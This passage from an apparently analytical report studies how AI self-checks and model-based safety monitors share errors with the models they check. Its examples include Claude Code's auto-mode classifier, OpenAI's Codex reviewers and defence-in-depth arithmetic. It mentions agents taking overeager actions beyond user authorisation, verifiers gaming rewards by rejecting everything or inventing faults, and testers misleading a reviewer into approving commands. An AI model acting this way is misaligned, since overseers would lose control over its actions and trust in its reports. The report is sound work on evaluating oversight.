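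These figures describe probes, not the models' written verdicts. Gorbett and colleagues also measured the probability that each model gave to "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true. With the cut-off set so that both methods accepted the same number of claims, false agreement was 13.3% for these outputs and 9.1% for the mass-mean probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent. The models did not reason before answering, so a verifier that works through a problem might share fewer errors, or different ones.

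### Detecting shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without this information, by testing claims in pairs where exactly one must be true:

- Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two.
- Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two.

A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, even if nobody knows which one. The share of pairs where this happens, which the paper calls the *consistency floor*, is therefore a lower bound on false agreement.

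Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If both also accept the true claim in six of those ten, the floor is 6% and the real rate of false agreement is 10%. The floor leaves out the other four pairs because at least one model rejected the true claim in each.

The method cannot identify a *shared flip*, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their answers are consistent and look the same as when both models are right. Collecting more verdicts without labels does not help, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" on a pair turns a correct agreement into a shared flip without changing any verdicts.

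The share of false agreement that the floor detects depends on how the models answer. With their ordinary outputs, the share was 71% to 98%, depending on the dataset. But the models tended to say yes to everything, which produces many contradictions, and after an adjustment for this tendency the share fell to between 30% and 78%. A model trained to answer such pairs consistently could have a floor near zero and still make many shared errors.

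The method also needs valid pairs. If both claims in a pair are true, the method will wrongly count accepting both as an error. A developer who has another model write the opposite claims would therefore need to check them.

Even with perfect pairs, the floor shows how common shared errors are but doesn't identify all of them. In an experiment by Gorbett and colleagues, reading one model more accurately helped find these errors more than adding a second model did. They trained a detector to find false claims that two mass-mean probes had both accepted. The detector worked as well with one model's activations as with both models'. Ranking the same claims with the more accurate logistic probes worked better than either version of the detector.

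### One reviewer of each kind or two of the same?

Song tested whether one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together find more errors in documents and code than two Claude reviews in separate fresh sessions. The test used the same 30 pieces as the study of fresh sessions, written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. Every reviewer saw only the work, not the original request.

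| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| One by Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 (37.3%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 (42.7%) |
| Two by Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 (42.7%) |
| One by each | 85 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors than two Claude reviews did (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0 points). The two models missed some different errors, since only 35 of the 85 errors they found appeared in both reviews. But if they had found errors independently at these rates, together they would have found about 64%, so they missed more of the same errors than independent reviewers would have.

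GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer, as it found as many errors in one review as Claude found in two. The fairest test of mixing models therefore compares the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. Song could make this comparison for 29 of the 30 pieces, on which the mixed pair found 82 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference was 4.1 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit came from using a different model or a more capable one.

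The size of the gain from mixed pairs is also uncertain. Across the available runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The table compares the best result for each type of pair. The problems with Song's scoring and with the records of Claude's reviews apply here too.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker reviewer from another company, offered no clear advantage over a fresh Claude review. Gemini had an average F1 score of 24.0% when given both the original request and the work, compared with 28.6% for the fresh Claude review. It found fewer of the planted errors, but a larger share of the problems it reported matched a planted error.

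The best reviewer also depended on the type of work. Claude scored highest on code, with an F1 of 40.7%, while GPT-5.4 scored highest on tutorials, with 42.1% against Claude's 24.5%. Song did not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

A different model can introduce its own mistakes. Of 1,995 reported problems that did not match a planted error, Song attributed 187 to gaps or biases in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer flagged a feature or tool as nonexistent, typically one specific to the model that had written the work. A model with different training may catch errors that the generator misses, but it may also reject things the generator got right.

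### Why the results seem to conflict

Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the checker came from a different model family than the model that wrote the answer, while Gorbett and colleagues found that changing families hardly mattered. These results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish switching to a different model from switching to a different family.

In a self-check, the generator has already committed itself to the wrong answer. What matters is how often the verifier accepts an answer given that the generator was wrong, not how often both accept a randomly chosen false claim. For the fixed claims in Gorbett and colleagues' study, the closest equivalent is

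P(second model accepts | first model accepts) = FA / p₁.

If both models accept 21% of false claims, the correlations for the mass-mean probe give these results:

| Second judge of a false claim that the first model accepted | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| The same model, if its verdict never changes | 100% |
| Another model in the same family | 49% |
| A model from a different family | 42% |
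| A model with independent errors | 21% |

Using a different model as the checker makes a large difference in this example, while choosing one from a different family adds only a little more. This fits the code study, where combining different models achieved 44% of the possible gain, up from about a quarter. It also fits the finding that whether two models come from the same company has only a small effect on how often they share wrong answers.

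The table probably overstates how much a different model improves on a real self-check. A model that reconsiders an answer can reverse it, so it does not accept every error it has made. Neither model wrote the claims, so the table also doesn't measure how convincing a generator's real mistakes are. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges answers the other wrote.

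The medical audit comes closer to a real self-check. Its own-error excess shows that, after adjusting for differences in leniency, another model is less likely to accept a wrong answer than the model that wrote it. But a model that is much more lenient overall may still accept more of these errors than the model that made them.

A developer should test each possible verifier on both right and wrong answers from the generator, because a verifier that accepts fewer wrong answers may also reject more right ones. Suppose the generator gets 60% of questions right, and its self-check accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Another model accepts only 45% of the wrong answers, but also only 60% of the right ones. About 69% of the answers accepted by the self-check would be right, compared with 67% for the other model, which would also reject four times as many right answers.

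## Can a model's self-check be made to catch its own errors?

A developer who must rely on one model can redesign the check, train the model to do it, read the model's internal activations or use outside evidence. Training has produced the best results. A trained 7-billion-parameter model rejected 76% of its wrong answers to mathematics questions and only 6% of its right ones. A redesigned check for medical images also let fewer errors through, but it rejected many more right answers. It is less clear that either approach stops a model from favouring its own errors.

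### A smaller question about the image

In an ordinary self-check, the model judges its whole answer again. Jin and colleagues propose *MirageCheck*, in which the model instead answers a question about one visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative. The method uses the same model throughout, needs no training, and rechecks only answers that passed the ordinary self-check.

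Suppose a model looks at a chest X-ray and diagnoses a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. The patient really has a pleural effusion, which is fluid in the same space. The self-check accepts the wrong diagnosis. The model then answers the question again in a fresh context, without seeing its first answer, and this time says "pleural effusion". That second answer is the *rival*, and three steps follow:

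1. **Contrast.** The model sees both diagnoses but not the image, and writes a neutral question about a detail on which they differ. Air looks dark on an X-ray and fluid looks white, so it asks whether the abnormal area is dark or white.
2. **Measure.** In a new context, the model sees the image and this question but neither diagnosis. It reports that the area is white, and the system freezes that observation.
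3. **Bind.** The model sees the observation and the two diagnoses in random order, without knowing which came first. It decides that a white area fits an effusion. The original answer was a pneumothorax, so the system withdraws its acceptance.

The rival answer only determines what to look for. When Jin and colleagues counted the second answer as a vote in a test on two of the datasets, accuracy stayed at 63.0%. When the recorded observation guided the choice, accuracy rose to 64.3% and the false acceptance rate fell from 63% to 48%. The model could also see its reasoning from the second attempt, so the observation may not account for all of the improvement.

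The method still depends on the model's knowledge and its ability to read the image. A model that has wrongly learned that air looks white on an X-ray will draw the wrong conclusion from a correct observation. If it cannot detect the abnormal area, the smaller question is no easier than the original.

### How much the redesign gains

The strongest alternative that Jin and colleagues tested was *self-grounded verification* (SGV), in which the model describes the relevant findings before it sees the proposed answer. The table shows averages over six models and five datasets. The paper gives the first and last columns, and the middle one can be calculated from them.

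| Check | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-check | 73% | 16% | 56% |
| SGV | 59% | 26% | 58% |
| MirageCheck | 40% | 38% | 61% |

By these averages, MirageCheck lowers false acceptance from 58.89% to 39.51% compared with SGV, a drop of 19.4 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a drop of 14.6 points, which matches a second table, arranged by model, where the averages are 59.4% and 44.8%. Both tables cover the same 30 settings, so their averages should agree, and the paper doesn't explain why they differ. The second table also gives MirageCheck a balanced accuracy of 59.8%, compared with 61.2% in the first.

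Even with MirageCheck, an improved self-check, acceptance is only weak evidence that an answer is right. Acceptance by MirageCheck raises the chance that an answer is right from 41% to between 50% and 52%, while acceptance by the ordinary self-check raises it to about 45%.

On MedXpert-QA, a set of expert-level questions, the method made the self-check stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. False acceptance fell from 76% to 42%, but the model also rejected more than half of the right answers. Balanced accuracy was 51.8%, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary self-check.

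Elsewhere, strictness alone cannot explain the gain. Rejecting accepted answers at random removes the same share of right and wrong ones, which can only move balanced accuracy towards 50%, but MirageCheck raised it from 56% to 64% on PMC-VQA. Jin and colleagues ran a random control on the same dataset, but it withdrew only about 9% of acceptances, while MirageCheck withdrew 19% of the correct ones and 44% of the false ones. The control was therefore not matched to MirageCheck, although the paper says it was.

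Given that 44%, MirageCheck seems to find rivals in some way besides re-solving, but the paper doesn't explain how. On the same dataset, re-solving gave a different answer for only about 10% of the false acceptances, which would leave MirageCheck nothing to contrast in the rest.

#### Which steps matter

Jin and colleagues removed one step at a time on a sample from PathVQA, a dataset of mostly pathology images:

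| Version | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All three steps | 53% | 58% |
| Without Contrast | 72% | 53% |
| Without Measure | 69% | 55% |
| Without Bind | 69% | 45% |

Every step contributed, and without Bind the verdicts were worse than guessing. Hiding information within the steps made less difference. Letting the model see both answers during Measure raised false acceptance by 3.0 points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.6). Revealing the original answer during Bind raised it by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from asking a narrower question, and less from hiding the model's earlier answer.

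#### In a feedback loop

MirageCheck also kept average accuracy level at 41.27% over five rounds of revision, whereas ordinary self-checks lowered it to 38.58%. It cut the share of initially wrong cases that were falsely accepted at least once from 88% to 43%. But for MedGemma, the model with the largest own-error odds ratio, this share rose on three of the five datasets.

Keeping the first answers would have given almost the same accuracy as running the loop. The recheck also takes a lot of computation, averaging about nine model calls per answer on the two datasets where Jin and colleagues counted them. Nine ordinary self-checks took about as much computation but accepted 76% of wrong answers, compared with 56% for MirageCheck.

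Jin and colleagues did not repeat their crossed design with MirageCheck. The false acceptance rate could therefore be lower because models catch more errors from all models, while still accepting their own errors more often than others' by the same margin.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

Reinforcement learning can train checking as a separate skill. The model first answers a question, and a program compares the answer with a reference. The model then receives the question and its own answer, reasons about them and judges whether the answer is correct. It earns a reward if its judgement matches the program's result, so training favours reasoning that leads to correct judgements.

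A simple reward has a flaw. As the model improves, most of its answers are right, and it can earn most of the reward by accepting everything. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* avoids this by training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, changed the reward instead. If a model gives G answers to a question, of which G_c are correct and G_i incorrect, the rewards are

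- 2G_i / G for accepting a right answer
- 2G_c / G for rejecting a wrong answer

and nothing for a mistaken verdict. With six right answers out of eight, accepting a right one earns 0.5 and rejecting a wrong one earns 1.5. Accepting everything then earns 3 points out of a possible 6, exactly as much as rejecting everything.

#### The best results

Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, trained models to answer, check the answer in the same conversation, and revise it only if the check rejects it. They report separately how the models judged their own right and wrong answers on MATH-500:

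| Model | Wrong answers rejected, before and after | Right answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4% → 66% | 53% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% → 76% | 58% → 94% |

The improvement may be partly due to format. Before training, both models had a balanced accuracy well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that many of their verdicts were missing or unreadable. The results after training don't have this problem. The larger model's acceptance of an answer then has a likelihood ratio of about 4, compared with 1.15 in the medical audit, and raises the chance that the answer is right from 80% to 94%.

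Catching an error did not usually lead to a correct answer. The larger model rejected wrong answers to about 15% of questions, but revision raised its accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.3%. The check is much more useful for deciding which answers to withhold than for correcting them.

A small change to the reward can ruin the verifier. When Jiang and colleagues let the reward for a revised answer also count towards the verdict before it, the model learned to call every answer wrong, because a rejection gave it another attempt and credit if that attempt succeeded.

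#### When average accuracy hides the errors

Zhang and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter model correctly judged whether its own MATH-500 answers were right 87.2% of the time. About 83.6% of its answers were right, so accepting every answer would have scored almost as well. These figures and the reported F1 score imply that the model still accepted roughly 73% of its wrong answers. This estimate is rough because the accuracy and F1 score given for the untrained model cannot both describe the same set of verdicts.

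On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly judged whether its own answer was right 56.7% of the time. It answered 43% of the problems correctly, so a verifier that rejected every answer would have scored about the same.

The verdicts could still help choose between answers. Zhang and colleagues had each model attempt every problem 16 times and gave more weight to answers that the model rated as likely to be right. Compared with a simple majority vote, this raised the smaller model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 52.0% to 57.7%, but lowered the larger model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 21.7% to 19.0%.

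#### Checking as a separate skill

Training a model to answer questions does not reliably teach it to check answers. *Learning to Self-Verify* compared the two kinds of training by having Qwen2.5 models judge solutions written by a DeepSeek model:

| Model | Before training | Trained to answer | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 46% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60% | 55% | 66% |
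| Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | 69% | 70% |

The smallest model gained most from learning to check, while learning to answer helped the largest almost as much as learning to check did. Learning to check also improved the models' own answers. After training only on verdicts, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 38.4% of questions correctly on average across six tests, compared with 38.9% after training on answers, and its solutions were about a quarter as long.

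How a model learns to check its answers may affect how independent the check is. *S²R* (2025) found that existing models tend to check an answer by solving the problem again, which can repeat the original mistake. Its alternative training examples come from models instructed to verify the answer without re-solving the problem, for example by substituting a proposed solution into an equation.

Proofs need a more detailed reward, because Shao and colleagues noticed that a verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while making up the faults it reported. They trained a second verifier to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. Adding its judgment to the reward raised the average quality of the first verifier's reports, as rated by the second verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96 without lowering the accuracy of the scores.

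### Does training remove the own-error excess?

None of these studies measures whether a model favors its own errors. Zhang and colleagues had several models judge the same trained model's answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged them more accurately than the trained model itself did, at 90.2%, while GPT-4o was less accurate, at 85.2%. Because all the answers came from one generator, we can't tell from these figures whether a verifier is lenient in general or favors its own errors.

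*Learning to Self-Verify* tested its models on their own answers and on another model's, and Jiang and colleagues also used an outside set of solutions. Neither study adjusted for differences between its two sets. Adjusting for them would require running the crossed design from the medical audit once before training and once after.

Training could make a model accept fewer errors without reducing its relative tendency to accept its own errors over other models' errors. Suppose a model accepts 80% of its own errors and 60% of comparable errors from other models, and training lowers these rates to 40% and 20%. The model now accepts half as many of its own errors, but its odds of accepting them are still about 2.7 times its odds of accepting the other models' errors.

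Two of the methods also leave out the errors most likely to be coupled. *Learning to Self-Verify* discards questions that the model gets wrong on every attempt, because they provide little useful signal. The reward used by Zhang and colleagues has the same effect, because if no answer is correct, G_c is 0 and rejecting a wrong answer earns nothing. These questions include the mistakes the model makes every time, which are the hardest for it to detect.

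Shao and colleagues had human experts score the first proofs, but in the last two rounds of training the verifiers labelled new proofs automatically. A proof got full marks if repeated checks found no genuine fault. If every check missed an error, the proof would still be labelled correct, and the next verifier would learn to accept that error. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, which limits the problem but doesn't rule out rare errors that every check misses.

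### Signals inside the model

A model's activations might contain evidence of an error even when the model judges its answer correct. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues looked for such evidence in Gemma 3 27B as it checked its answers to 7,227 trivia questions (*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, 2026). The model accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones.

A linear probe on the model's activations at the line break immediately after the answer predicted the verdict the model would later give on its answer, with an AUROC of 0.99. A language model processes text from left to right, so these activations can reflect the question and the answer but not the later request to check them. Among wrong answers alone, the probe's AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.72 for a prediction from the model's stated confidence and token probabilities.

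The 96% figure measures how well the probe predicts the model's judgment of its own answer, not how many errors the probe detects. When the model is about to accept a wrong answer, the probe will usually predict that acceptance. Kumaran and colleagues did not train a probe to predict whether the first answer was right. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier for that purpose, and it did worse on self-consistent errors.

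The study gives some evidence that a check can go beyond the first answer. Among wrong answers, the model's stated confidence predicted whether it would accept the answer, but the probabilities it had assigned to its words did not. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to human memory, since a person may fail to recall a name but recognise that a suggested name is wrong. When the model answered each question again after checking, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, even though it always chose its most probable words and received no outside help.

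They also tested whether the signal affects the verdict. Scrambling the model's representation of the answer almost eliminated its ability to detect errors. Restoring the original activations at the line break recovered about three quarters of that ability. Removing the signal at the line break without scrambling the answer had no effect, apparently because the last word of the answer carries the same information.

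The signal is much weaker for predicting which errors the model can fix. Among 856 wrong answers that the model changed, the probe's AUROC for predicting which changes would succeed was only 0.61, although the model's outward behaviour predicted this no better than chance. The probe scored between 0.81 and 0.86 when GPT-4o had written the wrong answers. But Gemma could answer many of those questions correctly, so the higher scores are weak evidence of how well the probe works on Gemma's own mistakes.

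### Evidence from outside the model

Running a program is the most direct way to check it without repeating the model's reasoning. Pombal and colleagues found that when GPT-5 could only read its own programs, it missed 38% of the tests they failed. Running the tests exposed all of these failures, because the computer follows the code as written, regardless of how GPT-5 understood it.

Tests catch errors only in the cases they cover. All 48 programs in the experiment by Ron and colleagues had passed an entry test, yet many used the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, while the smallest circle that contains them has a radius of 5.

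If a model with this misconception writes its own tests, it may choose points for which the mistake makes no difference. It may also use these three points but record the wrong expected result, such as that they do not fit inside a circle of radius 6. In either case, the faulty program would pass. Running the code avoids errors in predicting what the program does, but the program and its tests can still be based on the same misunderstanding of what the program should do. Examples from the user, or expected results from a separately written program, are less likely to reflect that misunderstanding.

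A proof checker works in a similar way. In a language such as Lean, a program checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a persuasive explanation cannot make it accept an invalid step. This is a much stronger guarantee than 64 acceptances by a language model, which may miss the same gap every time.

A proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. If a model wrote that statement, it may have translated the question incorrectly. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never gives a negative result, so 3 − 5 is 0. A model that uses natural numbers where the question meant integers can therefore give a valid proof that a − b is never negative, which is false for integers.

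A model that misread the question when it answered may misread it in the same way when it writes the formal statement. So someone other than the model still has to compare that statement, and any definitions it introduces, with the original question. This is often much less work than checking the proof, which can be thousands of times longer.

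## What does coupling mean for self-checks as a safety mechanism?

Many AI agents now run commands and change files without a person approving each step. Often a model approves the steps instead, but its approval is rarely the only protection. The agent may also work in a *sandbox*, which limits the files and networks it can reach, and a person may review the result. Using several safeguards together is called *defence in depth*. Each safeguard can be imperfect, because harm occurs only if they all fail together.

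The benefit of adding safeguards depends on whether they fail in the same cases. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the ten add no protection.

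Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe, such as training on human feedback, and tentatively concluded that many would fail under the same conditions. They did not study self-checks, but one of their conclusions applies here: a less reliable safeguard can be more useful than a reliable one if it fails in different cases. Suppose an existing safeguard misses ten errors in every 100. Adding one that catches 90% of all errors doesn't help if it misses the same ten. Adding one that catches only half of all errors, including five of those ten, halves the number that get through.

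### One model that writes, reviews and tests

In software, the same model may now write a program, review it for security flaws and write the tests. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that existing standards for independent review don't detect this problem. They require the reviewing organisation to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer, but two companies can meet all three requirements and still use the same model.

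Ghanem adapts a formula from research on N-version programming. Let b(x) be the chance that the builder introduces a flaw in task x, and t(x) the chance that the reviewer misses the flaw. If the two err independently on any given task, the share of tasks in which a flaw gets through is

E[b(X)t(X)] = E[b(X)] · E[t(X)] + Cov(b(X), t(X)).

The covariance is positive if the reviewer tends to miss flaws in the tasks where the builder tends to introduce them. In this invented example, half of the tasks are easy and half are hard:

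| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder introduces a flaw | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| Reviewer misses the flaw | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Flaw gets through | 0.1% | 4.5% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the two averages would give 1.5%, so the covariance adds 0.8 percentage points. Difficulty alone causes the increase here. The reviewer doesn't favour the builder's work, and the two could be unrelated models.

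Ghanem proposes measuring the problem with a *coincident-failure ratio*, which is the reviewer's miss rate on the builder's flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. A ratio of 1 would mean independence. In the example, the reviewer misses 46% of the builder's flaws (2.3/5) but would miss 30% of flaws spread evenly over the tasks, so the ratio is about 1.5.

The ratio is easier to measure than an own-error odds ratio because it needs only one reviewer, but it is also easier to misread. It will exceed 1 if the independent flaws are unusually obvious, even if the two models have nothing in common. Ghanem's paper reports no experiment of its own and hypothesizes that builder, reviewer and tester fail together.

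### How many harmful errors get through?

Suppose a model's check misses 30% of other models' errors, so the odds of a miss are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. In the medical audit by Jin and colleagues, the own-error odds ratio was 3.17 for Qwen3-VL and 8.53 for MedGemma, the highest of the six. Multiplying 0.43 by these ratios gives odds of 1.36 and 3.66, which means the check would miss about 58% of the model's own errors at Qwen3-VL's ratio and 79% at MedGemma's.

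The table applies these rates to an agent that makes a harmful error in 1% of its actions, or 100 errors in 10,000 actions:

| Assumption | Errors missed | Harmful errors that pass, per 10,000 actions | Share of all actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own errors are no harder to catch | 30% | 30 | 0.30% |
| Own-error odds ratio of 3.17 | 58% | 58 | 0.58% |
| Own-error odds ratio of 8.53 | 79% | 79 | 0.79% |
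| No check | 100% | 100 | 1.00% |

A developer who had tested the check only on other models' errors would expect it to stop 70 of the 100 harmful errors, but it would stop only 42 or 21.

This is only an illustration, because the odds ratios come from small models answering questions about medical images, and an agent's harmful actions are a very different kind of error. The odds ratios also compare errors on the same question, so they overstate the effect on an average miss rate. If the random intercepts had a total variance of 4, the approximation from Pavlou and colleagues would reduce the 58% and 79% to about 48% and 63%.

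### What developers do now

#### Anthropic's automatic approvals

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users to approve most commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests and often stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 decides instead. This is strictly self-verification only when the agent also runs on Sonnet 4.6, but the agent and the classifier always come from the same model family.

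The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a bad command, or the output of earlier commands. When Anthropic included this material, the classifier did worse on a test of *overeager* actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

The deployed system missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Anthropic calls the 17% a false negative rate because its classifier looks for danger, but it corresponds to the false acceptance rate of a self-check. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

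In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) doesn't clearly authorise a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history. The agent had presumably misinterpreted the request in the same way, so these misses look like coupled errors. To test whether they are, Anthropic would have to give the same 52 actions to unrelated models.

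Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. They refused about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests.

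A weak self-check may therefore still be better than a tired person's review. But the researchers had inserted the dangerous commands, so the 89% doesn't measure how well the classifier catches Claude's own mistakes. Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk, and it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

#### OpenAI's action and code reviews

OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent, running GPT-5.4, that reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. In a typical 10,000 actions, about 720 need review and the reviewer denies seven. After four of those denials, Codex finds a safer way to continue.

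In tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. According to the paper, the reviewer does not guarantee security, because testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

OpenAI also uses Codex to review code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, state that the code generator and the reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. They looked for signs that the model reviews its own code less well:

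- When the reviewer commented on code written by Codex, 46% of the comments led to a change, compared with 53% for human-written code.
- The reviewer found a smaller share of the known bugs in code written by Codex, and the share fell faster when it had less computation to use.

They judge the reviewer to be "similarly effective" on both kinds of code so far, but acknowledge that there is no clean, direct measurement.

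Neither comparison can rule out coupling. The first measures how often the reviewer's comments are useful, not how many bugs it misses. The second uses only bugs that an earlier review model found and people confirmed. It therefore leaves out the bugs that the earlier model missed, which a related model is most likely to miss again.

#### Reviewers from another family

GitHub has taken a different approach with Rubber Duck, an experimental feature of its command-line coding agent that has a model from a different family review the agent's plans and work. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* explains that a model reviewing its own output has the same training data and blind spots that produced the output. The evidence on false agreement suggests that using a different family helps only modestly, so GitHub's choice of reviewer still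 needs testing on the agent's real errors.

The same concern applies to pre-release tests. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that most of the models that evaluated Opus 4.8 came from its own family. Their agreement may therefore reflect shared assumptions.

### How to test and report a self-check

#### Use the model's own errors and the deployed format

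Testing a self-check only on other models' errors can miss the problem completely. When the model that Khullar and colleagues studied rated its own patches without a fresh context, the AUROC was 0.89 or 0.92, depending on the format. On another model's patches, it was 0.99 in both formats. A developer who tested only on another model's patches would have seen no reason to avoid either format, and might have set an approval threshold that let too many failures through.

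Developers have a reason to check an answer in the same conversation, even though that format is worse, because a follow-up question can reuse computation and so needs less of it than a fresh context. Any change to the prompt or to either model can also change the miss rate, so the developer should repeat the test after each update.

Real errors are hard to collect in sufficient numbers when they are rare, as Anthropic's 52 cases show. Synthetic errors can fill gaps in the test, but the developer should report those results separately.

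#### Report false acceptance separately from accuracy

When harmful actions are rare, almost any check has high accuracy. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, and the check has the error rates of Anthropic's classifier. In 10,000 actions, it approves 17 of the 100 harmful ones and blocks about 40 harmless ones. It is right 99.4% of the time, compared with 99% for a check that approves everything.

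The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. When Claude Code's classifier blocks a harmless action, the agent usually finds another way to do the task, but when the classifier approves a harmful one, the agent may permanently delete data.

#### Treat approval as weak evidence and calculate what a rejection is worth

In the earlier example, an action has a 1% chance of being harmful before the check. Even if the check never blocks a harmless action, approval lowers that chance only to 0.58% if the odds ratio is 3.17, or to 0.79% if it is 8.53. A reduction this small is a poor reason to skip a review that the action would otherwise have received.

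A rejection can be much stronger evidence. Anthropic's classifier blocks 83% of overeager actions and 0.4% of ordinary ones, so a block multiplies the odds that an action is harmful by about 200. What that means in practice depends on how common harmful actions are:

| Share of actions that are harmful | Harmful actions blocked, per 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked, per 10,000 | Share of blocked actions that are harmful |
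|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83 | 40 | 68% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 40 | 2% |

The developer then has to decide whether the harm prevented justifies the false alarms. For code review, Trębacz and colleagues weigh the expected benefit of a correct comment against the effort of checking it and the expected harm from a false alarm. By the same reasoning, blocks that are right only 17% of the time are worthwhile if a false alarm wastes a minute and a harmful action could delete a database. If each false alarm interrupts an engineer for an hour, users may turn the check off.

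#### Measure coupling before counting the check as a separate layer

Suppose a model makes 100 harmful errors in every 10,000 actions, another safeguard catches all but three, and the developer's limit is one. A self-check that misses 30% of errors would appear to meet the limit, since 30% of three is 0.9. If it instead misses 58% or 79% of the model's own errors, an average of 1.7 or 2.4 get through. If it misses every error that the other safeguard misses, all three get through.

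The miss rate that matters is therefore the one on errors that have already passed the other safeguards. Anthropic's study of paid testers contains enough information to calculate it for a person and a classifier:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only six (5%) of the 116 that auto mode allowed. If the testers' failures had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise as dangerous, as in Ghanem's formula. Adding a person's approval to auto mode would have reduced missed commands only from 116 to 110.

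People can also become less independent if they read the model's verdict first. Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing it.

### Why keep a self-check?

A self-check can be worth running even when it is strongly coupled to the agent's errors. In the earlier example, the check still stops 21 of 100 harmful errors at the highest odds ratio. For code, Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code.

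Ghanem's framework goes further than this evidence supports. Under it, a review by a model that shares the builder's origins counts for nothing, however many copies take part. That is a cautious rule for deciding how much freedom to give an agent, but a developer who applied it to every use of self-checks would lose a way to catch some errors with little effort.

A self-check can also decide which cases need a stronger review. In Anthropic's classifier, a fast first stage gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same information before deciding.

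| | Overeager actions missed | Ordinary actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

If 1% of actions are harmful, the first stage flags about 935 of every 10,000, and the slower second stage has to examine only those. In this system, the second stage makes the check much less disruptive by clearing most of the false alarms, but it also lets through about ten harmful actions that the first stage had caught.

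Sending all 935 to a person would probably work badly, given how quickly the testers' attention declined. Claude Code returns control to the user only after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

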